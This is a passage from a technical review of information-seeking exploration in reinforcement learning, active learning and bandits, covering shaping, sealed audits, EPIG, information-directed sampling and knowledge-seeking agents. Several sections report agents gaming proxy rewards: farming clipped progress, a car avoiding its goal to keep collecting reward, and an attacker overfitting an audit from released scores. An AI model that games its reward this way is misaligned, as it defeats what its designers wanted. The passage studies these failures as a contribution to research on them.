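Here σⱼ² is the networks' disagreement about the j-th number they predict, and σ² is the noise. Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound on the information gain. Because the networks also predict the reward, part of the bonus comes from learning about the task. The agent maximises its expected task reward plus two bonuses, one for varying its actions and one for information. The weight on information rises when the current policy seeks less information than a slowly updated copy of itself, and otherwise falls.

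In tests on standard simulated robots, with five runs per method, this information-seeking agent matched or beat all the alternatives. Sukhija and colleagues then added a penalty for large movements, under which agents that explore at random often learn to stay still. Agents with a fixed weight or with Chen and colleagues' constraint also did poorly, while the information-seeking agent did best. Agents that spent the first quarter of training only exploring came closer to it, but the researchers had to set the length of that phase by hand. Almost everything these robots can learn is about how their own bodies move, which they need for the task. The tests therefore give little evidence of how an agent would perform when surrounded by learnable but irrelevant facts.

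In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (October 2026), Kandemir and Çelikok analyse agents based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a single objective combines expected reward and expected information. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows how the world works and acts optimally. They prove that when the weight on information stays fixed, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, in which case the agent never stops losing reward.

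An information-gain bonus can fail by shrinking too fast to keep the agent exploring. After N tries of an action, the information from another try shrinks as 1/N, but the likely error in the agent's estimate of the action's value shrinks only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, the information is about 0.01 and the error about 0.1, so multiplying the bonus by 10 balances them. After 10,000 tries, they are about 0.0001 and 0.01, and the same weight is ten times too small. An agent that has bad luck with the best action can underrate it, receive too small a bonus to try it again, and avoid it for good.

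Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by using the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible values. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. For a fixed task, this guarantee is still no better than that of methods that track their uncertainty about value directly. The information bonus has an advantage when an adversary chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data, because what the agent has learned about the world doesn't depend on the goal.

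They also formalise the example of the recorded television series, proving that an agent curious about how its world generates observations can be distracted by a worse action simply because that action produces many distinct observations. The agent's regret then grows with every episode for as long as new observations remain.

### Bonuses that cancel out around a loop

Potential-based shaping restricts the form of the bonus instead of its weight. The designer assigns each state s a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

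F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Adding up the discounted bonuses over T steps gives

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. Every policy then receives the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999. In tasks that do end, designers have to give all final states the same potential.

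An agent starts four cells from the exit of a corridor, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus its distance to the exit. Each step towards the exit earns 1 and each step back loses 1, so walking back and forth earns nothing. An agent that reaches the exit has collected 4 in total, whatever route it took. If the designer rewarded steps forward but didn't penalise steps back, the agent could collect 1 every two steps forever.

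Most novelty bonuses lack this form. They depend on how often the agent has seen a state as well as on the state itself, and they are never negative. The agent therefore earns a positive total bonus from any loop that contains something novel, because no negative term cancels the bonus when it returns to where it started. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses NovelD in its experiments, which rewards a rise in novelty from one state to the next but does not penalise a fall, so the terms do not cancel either. NovelD instead limits farming by rewarding only the first visit to a state in each episode.

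Rewarding information gain comes closer to preserving the best plan. Without discounting, the fall in entropy equals the change in a potential, defined as the negative entropy of the searcher's belief. In the eight-box problem, suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward and each bit gained adds λ. Every plan that finds the prize reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 0 and so earns a bonus of 3λ, and the best plan still takes 3.5 steps on average. The searcher now also has a reason to open the last box, because it loses 1 on every step until it does. But if it can use a step to learn an unrelated fact worth 1 bit, it ends the search knowing more and earns an extra λ, so it takes this detour when λ is above 1.

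### Potentials over what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues extend the theory to bonuses of this kind. They work with a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed as well as where it is. A potential φ can then depend on the whole history h:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Adding such a bonus provably never changes which learning algorithm is best, and no other form of bonus can guarantee this for every problem. As in the original result, the potential must fall to zero by the end, which it doesn't in the undiscounted box search with its unrelated fact.

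The theorem applies most directly to meta-learning, where one algorithm trains another to explore well. Lidayan and colleagues tested it with two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a budget of ten pulls. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. As a shaping bonus, this count helped the meta-learner find a good strategy sooner without preventing it from reaching the best one. When they used the count directly as a reward, the agent stuck with whichever lever paid out first, even if it was the 10% lever.

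An ordinary learning agent needs a stronger condition because its policy and the potential change at the same time. Lidayan and colleagues require that the potential never fall and that it have an upper limit. Its total rise over training is then finite, so for any small amount ε, there is a point after which the potential can't rise by more than ε and the bonus can't make a policy look better by more than ε. The bonus therefore doesn't distort the agent's final behaviour, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach it, so a long television series could still delay the agent.

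They also describe how to turn prediction-error curiosity into a safe bonus. Part of this bonus rewards the agent when its model reaches a new best accuracy on a fixed set of test transitions. Random pictures can't keep raising this accuracy, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch them.

### Signed progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, build a whole reward on the same idea of a fixed test. Compression progress, a form of learning progress, is the improvement in how well an agent's model predicts or compresses data. They measure it on a sealed audit, a test distribution that the agent can neither choose nor alter nor train on. If E(θ) is the model's loss on the audit with parameters θ, the reward is

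rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

and the total telescopes to E(θ₀) − E(θ_T), the model's overall improvement. The agent can't collect more reward than that, however it behaves. Random data in the audit can contribute only a limited amount, because no model can push its expected loss on them below their entropy.

A real audit contains only n test items, so the measured loss can differ from the true one. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This holds however long training lasts, because only the first and last losses matter. For N possible models and losses between 0 and R, Mittal and Gupta give the bound

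Δ ≤ R √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

which holds with probability 1 − δ. With R = 4.6, a thousand models, 512 test items and 95% confidence, 2Δ is about 0.94, a fifth of the range of the loss. For a network large enough to memorise the audit, the bound is useless.

The guarantee also depends on penalising the agent when it gets worse. Suppose the loss alternates between 1.0 and 0.6. Signed progress then alternates between +0.4 and −0.4 and adds up to zero. If the designer clips negative progress to zero, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 each time it relearns what it forgot, or 40 over 100 cycles, without improving. Some training methods for language-model agents also clip gains. In Mittal and Gupta's test of such cycles, clipped rewards added up to 1.42 while the true change was −0.07.

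If progress is scored on the agent's own data, there is no fixed test, and the agent can move from one easy topic to the next, improving on each while its performance elsewhere stagnates. In their experiment, progress measured this way was about 40 times as large as progress on the audit. Hou and colleagues' learning progress monitoring keeps the negative terms but scores each observation as it arrives, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

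Sealing also means limiting what the agent can learn from its scores. In another test, an attacker that saw only the released scores used 8,000 of them to overfit an audit of 200 items. It pushed the apparent improvement 3.24 above the true one, about twice the permitted 1.64, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, testing on a fresh sample each time, and using an audit of at least 3,200 items each kept the excess within the limit.

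### Safe bonuses and useful ones

A bonus that an agent can't exploit may still fail to help it explore. Mittal and Gupta tested this with a model that learned to solve grid puzzles. A scheduler chose which of 32 puzzle families to train on next, and eight of the families were pure noise. Only the reward that guided the scheduler changed between conditions.

| Reward for the scheduler | Accuracy on active cells | Share of training spent on noise |
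|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only (for reference) | 39.1% | 0% |
| Signed audit progress | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| None (uniform choice) | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |

Signed progress had the highest accuracy of the rewards, but it beat uniform choice by only about one percentage point and spent nearly as much training on noise as uniform choice did. A much larger gain was not possible in this test, since even avoiding noise perfectly added just 1.5 points. Mittal and Gupta describe the lead in accuracy as narrow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that signed progress directs training well, though it is good evidence that prediction error misdirects it.

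Lidayan and colleagues had a clearer result with the car in a valley, which must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When they rewarded the car directly for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal, but the car learned no faster than without the bonus. They suggest this is because the car loses the bonus each time it rolls back, even though the solution requires rolling back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance so far, which never falls, the car learned the task faster and without reward hacking.

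The last two bonuses were both safe, so the difference in learning came from how well each potential reflected the car's real prospects. The choice of potential matters in the same way in the eight-box problem. If the potential is −v*, where v* is the fewest expected steps remaining, a searcher that looks only one step ahead behaves perfectly. Halving eight boxes gives it a net reward of −1 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 0, while opening one gives −0.375. With one box left, opening it gives 0 and asking another question gives −1. But a designer who can calculate v* has already solved the problem. With entropy as the potential, both actions give −1 at the last box, so the searcher has to look further ahead to see why it should open the box.

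## Tests, labels and actions that inform without helping

Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases. Six need treatment A and two need treatment B. The doctor can choose between two tests. Test P splits the diseases into two groups of four, each containing one disease that needs B. Test Q separates the two diseases that need B from the other six.

Test P yields 1 bit about the disease, the most that any yes/no test can yield. But the probability that the patient needs treatment B is 1/4 before the test and 1/4 after either result, so P yields no information about the treatment. Test Q yields only 0.811 bits about the disease, but it shows which treatment the patient needs. The one-step rule picks P, and the doctor then has to run Q as well. Planning two steps ahead to maximise information about the disease doesn't favour starting with Q either, because the two tests together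 yield 1.811 bits in either order.

The result of P is a lasting fact that the doctor learns, unlike the random pictures on a noisy television, but it is as irrelevant as the colour of the prize in the box search. The remedy there was to count only information about the best action. This also works for the eight diseases, where P then scores 0 and Q scores 0.811, but it can fail badly in larger problems.

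### Telling decisions apart

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, studied how to reach a decision with as few tests as possible. They start from a known result in favour of information gain. If the aim is to identify the disease itself and the tests make no errors, the one-step rule needs on average at most

ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many tests as the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the rarest disease. For eight equally likely diseases this factor is 3.1, and for a thousand it is 7.9. A much better guarantee is probably out of reach, because finding a plan that beats a logarithmic factor is NP-hard (no known method can do it in reasonable time for large problems).

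The guarantee no longer holds if the doctor only needs to choose a treatment. Say there are a thousand equally likely diseases, only one of which needs treatment B, and each test checks for a single disease. Testing for the disease that needs B settles the treatment at once. But every test yields the same 0.011 bits about the disease, so the one-step rule does not favour that test. If the rule leaves it until last, the doctor needs about 500 tests on average. Even if the rule breaks ties at random, the average is about 334.

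Counting only information about the treatment fixes this, since checking for the B-disease is then by far the most informative test. Golovin and colleagues construct a problem in which this measure also fails. There are 1,024 equally likely diseases, each with its own treatment, and each disease has two variants that need the same treatment. One test reveals the variant. Each of ten other tests gives one binary digit of the disease's number, correct in one variant and flipped in the other. Together, the eleven tests identify the disease, but at the start no single test gives any information about the treatment.

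The doctor can also check for one disease at a time, which yields 0.011 bits. A rule that counts only bits about the treatment therefore checks diseases one by one and needs about 512 tests on average, as does a rule that maximises the value of information one step ahead. The plain measure works well here because each of the eleven tests yields a full bit about the disease and variant together. A fact that doesn't affect the decision by itself can make the next fact useful, but a one-step measure of relevance doesn't count this benefit.

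The repair that Golovin and colleagues propose, equivalence class edge cutting, scores tests differently. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions, and gives the edge a weight equal to the product of their probabilities:

w(h, h′) = P(h) · P(h′)

A test result cuts an edge when it rules out the hypothesis at either end. At each step, the rule selects the test with the highest expected weight of cut edges per unit of cost. Once every edge has been cut, all the remaining hypotheses call for the same decision.

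The eight diseases give 6 × 2 = 12 edges, all with the same weight. Test Q cuts all of them whatever the result. Test P leaves three A-diseases and one B-disease, so three edges remain.

| Test | Bits about the disease | Bits about the treatment | Edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 9 of 12 |
| Q | 0.811 | 0.811 | 12 of 12 |

Edge cutting ranks Q above P but gives P some credit, because P leaves fewer diseases for the doctor to tell apart later. This credit also solves the problem with the variants. Revealing the variant cuts 75% of the total weight, while checking a single disease cuts 0.3%, so the rule runs the eleven useful tests.

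Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected cost of edge cutting is at most

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times that of the cheapest plan that always settles the decision. The factor is 5.2 for the eight diseases and 16.2 for the 2,048 combinations of disease and variant. These are worst cases, and in both examples the rule does much better. The proof relies on diminishing returns: the weight that a test is expected to cut can only shrink as other results come in. Information about the treatment lacks this property. A digit test is worth nothing at first and a full bit once the doctor knows the variant.

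Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the method treats every possible pattern of results as a separate hypothesis and groups the patterns that would lead to the same decision after all the tests. This guarantees that the doctor makes the decision that the full set of tests would support, though that decision may still be wrong. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, a follow-up from 2016, points out that if the edges connect the underlying causes instead, noisy tests may leave some edges uncut even after the doctor has run every test.

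The number of patterns can grow exponentially, so Golovin and colleagues also developed a faster approximation. They tested it on identifying which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between lotteries. In 1,000 simulated runs, the approximation identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain did, and information gain beat choosing questions at random. One-step value of information did worse than random choice. But when the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. The constructed examples therefore show that large gaps can occur, but they are weak evidence of how much a typical user of information gain loses.

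### Choosing which data to label

Training a classifier usually requires people to label examples, which can be expensive. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples they should label next. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) describes edge cutting for this setting, with possible models as the hypotheses and labels as the test results. A more common approach is to choose the example whose label should yield the most information about the model's parameters θ. This is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

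BALD(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | x, y)]

Here x is the example, y is its unknown label, H is entropy and E_y averages over the possible labels. The score equals the uncertainty about the label minus the part that would remain if θ were known, so unlearnable noise adds nothing to an exact BALD score.

But users of a classifier usually want correct predictions, and the parameters matter to them only as a means to that end. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring information about the predictions instead. Their expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is

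EPIG(x) = E_x* { H[p(y* | x*)] − E_y H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] }

where x* is a random input of the kind that the model will have to classify and y* is its label. The score is the expected fall in uncertainty about y* once people have labelled x.

For example, suppose a model has to classify two kinds of image, and all images of the same kind share one of two possible labels. The common kind makes up 99% of the images the model will classify, and the model gives one label a 90% probability. The rare kind makes up the other 1%, and the model gives each label a 50% probability. Labelling a rare image yields 1 bit of information about the parameters and labelling a common one yields 0.469 bits, so BALD picks the rare image. EPIG weights each gain by the share of future images it helps classify. The rare image then scores 0.01 bits and the common one 0.464, so EPIG picks the common image.

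Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that labels can provide a lot of information about a function but almost none about the predictions the user wants. Their example uses a Gaussian process, a flexible model that treats the values of a function as closely related at nearby inputs and almost unrelated at distant ones. The user wants predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but the algorithm collects labels at inputs M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the ten labels yield about 5 bits about the function and practically nothing about its values between 0 and 1. As M increases, the information about the function grows without limit, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

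This example also explains an odd result in their experiments. They trained a model to separate two classes of points in a plane, with a budget of 50 labels. Giving BALD more unlabelled points to choose from made the final model less accurate, because a larger pool contains more points far from the rest, where the model is most uncertain, and BALD picked those. With a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random labelling, while EPIG did well. Each result is an average over 100 runs. The pool and test points came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them can't explain the failure.

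The gap was smaller on three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings. With 300 labels and 20 runs for each method, EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. Bickford Smith and colleagues then used three versions of a dataset of handwritten digit images.

| Version | Images available for labelling | Task | EPIG's advantage over BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
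| Curated | All ten digits, equally common | Recognise all ten digits | Appreciable |
| Unbalanced | Digits 5 to 9 ten times as common as 0 to 4 | Recognise all ten digits, equally common | Appreciable |
| Redundant | All ten digits, equally common | Tell 1s from 7s | Very large |

In the redundant version, 80% of the available images were irrelevant to the task. EPIG's advantage was largest there, as one would expect if BALD does worse because it ignores relevance.

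In these experiments, EPIG had a sample of the inputs that the model would later have to classify. When Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the unlabelled pool instead, EPIG still performed well on all three versions. This is surprising for the redundant version, because most of its target inputs were then irrelevant digits. The labels may have provided some of the missing information about which inputs mattered. People gave every digit other than 1 and 7 the same label, "neither", so the model did not need to tell those digits apart.

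Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the simpler repair of discarding irrelevant examples before using BALD won't work in general, because nobody can judge every example's relevance in advance. For instance, an unusual image may share features with the images that matter. EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification because it uses many target inputs to score each candidate.

BALD is a good choice when the user wants to know the parameters themselves, as scientists often do, for example when a parameter is a physical constant. It also suits simple models, such as linear ones, where learning the parameters typically improves all predictions. The conflict arises mostly in large, flexible models, whose parameters can change without affecting the predictions that the user needs.

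The idea of counting information about predictions is older than the name EPIG, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1992 paper by David MacKay. The 2021 paper also examines a variant that subtracts from BALD whatever would stay unknown even after people had labelled a whole test set. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses EPIG with Gaussian processes, where the formula is simpler because the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the observed value. This shows that others have adopted the measure, but it doesn't independently confirm that EPIG beats BALD.

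EPIG is also a proxy. In classification, maximising it is the same as minimising the model's own estimate of its error on future inputs, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. That estimate can be wrong if the model is badly mistaken. And if a doctor will act the same way whether a diagnosis is 90% or 99% certain, EPIG still gives a higher score to labels that increase the certainty.

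### Paying for information with reward

In the previous examples, the agent gathers information first and acts on it later. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, so every choice affects both what it earns and what it learns. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) compares several ways of balancing earning and learning.

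One option is to use exact information gain about the unknown parameters as the exploration bonus in the usual weighted sum. Russo and Van Roy use the example of a shop that recommends products to one customer to show how this can go wrong. The shop can display any selection of its n products. The customer picks her favourite from these and leaves a review that reveals how much she likes it. Her overall favourite is worth 1 to her, the next best 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, but the shop doesn't know her ranking.

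The shop doesn't need to learn anything here, because if it displays everything, the customer always finds her favourite and the reward is 1. Displaying everything a second time yields no new information, while hiding the favourite reveals which product comes second but halves the reward. With 100 products and a weight of 0.2 per bit, displaying everything again scores 1, and hiding the favourite scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 6.63 = 1.83. The shop therefore gives up reward to learn about products it never needs to rank. If it works down the ranking one product at a time, as Russo and Van Roy describe, it goes back to displaying everything only in period 71, after losing about 65 units of reward.

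Their alternative, information-directed sampling, counts only information about which action is best. At each step it minimises

Ψ = Δ² / g

where Δ is the expected regret of the next step and g is the expected information gain about the best action, A*. The agent may choose at random between actions, in which case Δ and g are averages, and it never needs to mix more than two. The shop already knows its best action, so it has no reason to experiment. The ratio also has no weight to tune.

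Common methods can fail in the opposite way, by ignoring useful information. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, and upper-confidence-bound methods choose the action with the highest plausible reward. Neither ever chooses an action that the agent knows isn't the best. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, exactly one of K numbered actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. The extra action is never the best, because its reward is at most 1/2, but the agent could identify the winning action from the exact reward.

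With K = 100, an ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields 0.08 bits, so its ratio is about 12. The extra action has an expected regret of 0.97 and yields 6.64 bits, so its ratio is 0.14. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once and then always picks the winner, for a total regret of 0.97. The two common methods try the ordinary actions one by one, and their total regret is 49.5 on average. Russo and Van Roy admit that this example is somewhat contrived, but they find similar behaviour in more practical problems, such as choosing a limited selection of products for a customer of unknown type.

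Rewarding only information that is immediately useful doesn't work either. The knowledge gradient, another common rule, values an action by how much a single observation is expected to improve the next decision. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A new action gives the same reward with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and it has a 20% chance of being good. One success would raise the new action's expected reward from 0.35 to 0.46, still below the familiar action's 0.5, while two in a row would raise it to 0.60. Because a single observation can't change the decision, the knowledge gradient assigns no value to trying the new action, and the agent never does. Information-directed sampling values the first observation because it reduces uncertainty about which action is better, so the agent tries the new action a third of the time at first.

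Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected regret over T steps is at most

√(Ψ̄ · H(A*) · T)

where Ψ̄ is the average ratio and H(A*) is the initial entropy of the best action. They give a similar bound for a version that seeks information about all the parameters, with the entropy of the parameters in place of H(A*). In the shop with 100 products, the customer's full ranking has an entropy of about 525 bits, while the best action has an entropy of zero.

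Russo and Van Roy derive the same specific guarantees from these bounds for information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling, so the bounds don't show that information-directed sampling is better. The evidence for an advantage comes from the constructed examples and from simulations of standard bandit problems, where it did better than both Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods. However, information-directed sampling can be hard to compute when there are many actions. It also looks only one step ahead, so it would assign no value to the test that reveals a disease's variant, because that test gives no information about the best treatment until the doctor has run other tests.

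### Choosing a learning target

Even identifying the best action can require more information than an agent is able to gather. A robot in a complicated environment may have more possible policies than it could ever compare. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, note that the number of bits needed to identify the environment completely is typically enormous or even infinite. An agent that tries to collect them all may spend its whole lifetime learning irrelevant facts, a problem they call the curse of curiosity.

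Lu and colleagues use the noisy television to illustrate information that doesn't help an agent reach its goal, although a long recorded series is a better example because the agent does learn from it. They also quote the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who remarked in 1966 that if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning that either has happened gives you the same amount of information.

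Even a simplified model of the environment may contain more than the agent needs. If most situations bring heavy losses, the agent should avoid them instead of paying to learn how they work. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that the designer choose a learning target, written χ, which is the thing that the agent tries to find out. A good target takes few bits to learn, and an agent that knows it can act with little regret. They prove the following bound, provided that the agent's uncertainty about the target never increases:

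Regret ≤ √(I(χ; E) · Σ Γₜ) + regret of acting on χ

I(χ; E) is the number of bits the target χ contains about the environment E, and Γₜ is the squared loss per bit at step t, much like the ratio in information-directed sampling. The first term limits the loss from learning the target, and the second is the loss from settling for that target. In this version, Γ can also include information that arrives several steps later, so an agent may get credit for an action that only makes later learning possible.

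Suppose a commuter has 1,024 possible routes, any of which could be the best. Identifying the best route takes 10 bits. The routes fall into 32 groups of similar routes, and identifying the best group takes only 5 bits, but picking any route from that group is 0.01 worse per trip than taking the best one. If Γ is 1 at every step for both targets, the bounds are as follows.

| Learning target | Bits | Bound over 1,000 trips | Bound over 100,000 trips |
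|---|---|---|---|
| The best route | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The best group of routes | 5 | 81 | 1,707 |

The upper bound on regret is smaller for the rougher target over 1,000 trips, but smaller for the exact target over 100,000. This suggests that the best target depends on how long the agent can use what it learns, although the actual regrets could compare differently.

A learning target doesn't have to appear in the agent's program. Lu and colleagues describe it as a way to reason about what a designer wants the agent to learn, and note that it is unclear what target, if any, the designers of some well-known agents had in mind.

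### When future tasks are unknown

Each of these repairs requires information that plain information gain does not. Edge cutting requires the right decision under each hypothesis, EPIG requires at least a rough sample of future inputs, and information-directed sampling requires the value of each outcome. To set a learning target, the designer has to judge what is worth knowing before the agent has explored. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore the facts that turn out to matter.

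Suppose the doctor can run a test for any split of the eight diseases. Identifying the disease takes three tests, while running Q alone takes one. If a new drug later made the exact disease important, a doctor who had run only Q would need another 2.25 tests on average. If the probability of this is r, starting with Q takes 1 + 2.25r tests on average, so identifying the disease at the start takes fewer tests only if r is above 8/9. Uncertainty about future needs is therefore a weak reason to gather broad information early, as long as the doctor can run the remaining tests later.

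The doctor has a stronger reason to run all three tests now if they need a tissue sample that won't keep, or if the patient will face many decisions that each depend on a different split of the diseases. In the second case, the three tests settle every decision, whereas running a separate test for each one costs more once there are more than three decisions.

Learning agents can often use a single model of the world for goals they receive only later, as in Schultheis and colleagues' experiments and Kandemir and Çelikok's analysis. Limiting such an agent to information relevant to its current decision would discard much of what makes information gain useful.

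## Knowledge-seeking agents and irreversible harm

An agent that may face any goal later has reason to learn as much as it can. Knowledge-seeking agents take this idea to its limit by making information their only objective. Orseau proposed the first one in 2011, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It needs no teacher to reward it and aims only to explore its world completely. Information becomes a proxy when a designer also wants something else, such as a robot that is still intact after mapping a building. The agent's only reason to keep the robot intact is that a broken robot learns nothing more.

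### What the agent maximises

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each of which assigns probabilities to observations for any series of actions. Let w(ν) be the agent's current belief in world ν, and let ξ be its overall forecast, the average of the worlds' forecasts weighted by w. An early version, the entropy-seeking agent, maximises the entropy of what it will observe:

V_H = −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

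Here e stands for a whole series of observations up to the end of the agent's lifetime. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced this with the expected information gain about which world the agent is in:

V_I = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

Like a prediction-error agent, the entropy-seeking agent keeps getting reward from flipping a fair coin. The information-seeking agent gets none from a coin it knows to be fair, because ν and ξ are then both ½ and the logarithm is zero. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be ¾ or ¼, the next flip is worth 0.19 bits to the information seeker and 1 bit to the entropy seeker. The two formulas coincide in worlds without randomness, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

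Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter mainly study an agent that considers every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and initially gives more belief to those with shorter programs. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), a Bayesian agent that maximises reward generally doesn't learn this. The same paper shows that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action for a knowledge-seeking agent, but nothing indicates when it has settled, so these agents are far from practical software.

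The formulas can rank actions wrongly when the run can end early. The 2015 paper gives an example with two equally likely worlds. Action α reveals which world the agent is in 10% of the time and otherwise ends the run. Action β reveals nothing and ends the run half the time. If the sum leaves out the endings, the entropy-seeking agent scores α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so it prefers the action that teaches it nothing. The paper's remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the remaining observations so that they add up to one. Action α then scores 1 bit and β scores 0, which is the right order for learning. However, the rescaled score ignores α's 90% chance of ending the run.

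### A button that may be a trap

Suppose a robot explores a building for ten steps, and each safe step yields 0.3 bits of information. It can also use one step to press a button, which has a one-half probability of dropping it through a trapdoor into a sealed, empty room. Pressing the button yields 1 bit, because either outcome shows what the button does, but a robot in the sealed room has nothing left to learn.

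Under the one-step rule, the robot presses the button first, because pressing gains 1 bit and a safe step gains only 0.3. Half the time it survives and has nine safe steps left, so its expected total is 1 + ½ × 9 × 0.3 = 2.35 bits. It would have gained 3 bits by never pressing the button, so the rule does badly even at gaining information. With a planner that maximises total information over the whole run, the robot takes the nine safe steps first and presses last, for 9 × 0.3 + 1 = 3.7 bits. The robot is still lost half the time, because survival counts only as a means to more information, and there is no more to gain after the last step.

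This is consistent with another result of Orseau and colleagues, who show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An information seeker avoids a known trap because entering it yields 0 bits now and 0 bits afterwards. It also puts off entering a suspected trap while there is plenty to learn elsewhere, as the planner does for nine steps. This protection lasts only as long as the agent would lose more information by entering the trap than it would gain.

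This can happen without a fixed final step. Suppose the run is endless, the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, and all safe steps yield the same amount of information. At 0.3 bits per step the agent never presses, but below about 0.18 bits it presses at once. If the agent's initial belief has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the yield of safe steps eventually falls below that threshold.

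The planner's caution also depends little on how dangerous the button is. In the ten-step run, pressing is worth 0.72 bits whether the chance of a trap is 20% or 80%, so the planner presses the button last in either case. It leaves the button alone only when it is about 95% sure that there is a trap or that there isn't.

### Robots that fail to return

Otte and Sofge, in *Path Planning for Information Gathering with Lethal Hazards and No Communication*, consider robots that search for survivors in terrain with invisible hazards and no radio contact. A robot can deliver its findings only by reaching a base. If it doesn't arrive, its findings are lost, but the planner uses its absence as evidence about hazards on its assigned path.

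Suppose a robot's path crosses two cells, one with a 10% chance of containing a hazard and the other with a 50% chance, and hazards always destroy the robot. If the robot arrives, both cells are clear. If it doesn't, the probabilities rise to 18% and 91%. As with the button, visiting a cell with a 50% chance of a hazard is more informative than visiting a safer or more dangerous one.

The planner chooses the path with the highest value of

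c_T · P(return) · I_T + c_H · I_H

where I_T is the expected information about survivors, I_H is the expected information about hazards, and the user sets the two weights. Only the first term shrinks with the risk, because a lost robot still provides information about hazards.

Otte and Sofge tested the method on simulated 15 by 15 grids with 20 survivors and 10 hazards. Each robot could make 25 moves and had a 1% chance of breaking down on each one. They report averages over 30 random grids for hazards that destroy 60% of the robots that enter, and say that the methods ranked similarly at other levels of danger. Their planner did best on the weighted objective for every set of weights they chose. It beat a one-step rule, even though they gave that rule the unrealistic advantage of using lost robots' intended paths. A random walk did worse than the one-step rule, and a planner that ignored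 hazards did worst of all. When its robots failed to return, that planner did not update its estimates of where survivors were, so it sent the next robot down the same path.

Attention to hazards thus improves the search, but it doesn't make the planner protect its robots. In one run, after 300 trips, the planner's estimates were accurate for all 10 hazards and 19 of the 20 survivors. It was then sending robots into a cell it had correctly identified as hazardous to find out whether a survivor was there. Hazards in that run destroyed half the robots that entered, so even without breakdowns, an average of one robot would be lost for each successful visit. Otte and Sofge assume that robots are expendable and that losing them matters very little compared with the information. On that assumption, the planner is doing what its users want, but its formula would select the same trips if the robots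 were expensive.

### Agents that must try everything

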